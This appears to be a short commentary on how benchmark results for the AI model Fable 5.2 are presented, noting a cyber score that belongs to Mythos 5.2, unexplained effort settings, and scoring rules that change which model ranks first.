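The "Fable 5.2" column lists a score of 76.3% on the cyber benchmark CyScenarioBench, but that score belongs to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic labels it clearly, but most customers can't use Mythos, and Fable sends many cyber requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61% in the same row. According to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so Mythos's 15-point lead could reflect easier questions. On a scientific benchmark with scores for both versions, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable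 5.2 scores 74.6%, which suggests that the safeguards barely lower performance there.

Anthropic uses each model's highest available effort unless it says otherwise. On one coding benchmark, Fable 5.2 is labeled "Xhigh" and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is labeled "Medium", and the page doesn't explain why. More effort doesn't always produce a better score. The June correction showed that Fable 5 had done best on a business simulation at "high" effort rather than "max". If a company tries every level and reports the best, it should say so.

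The scoring rule can also change which model comes first. On a test of professional work called AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Opus 5.5 when graders follow a marking scheme (66.1% to 61.2%), but lower on a rating scale like the one used in chess (1785 to 1800).
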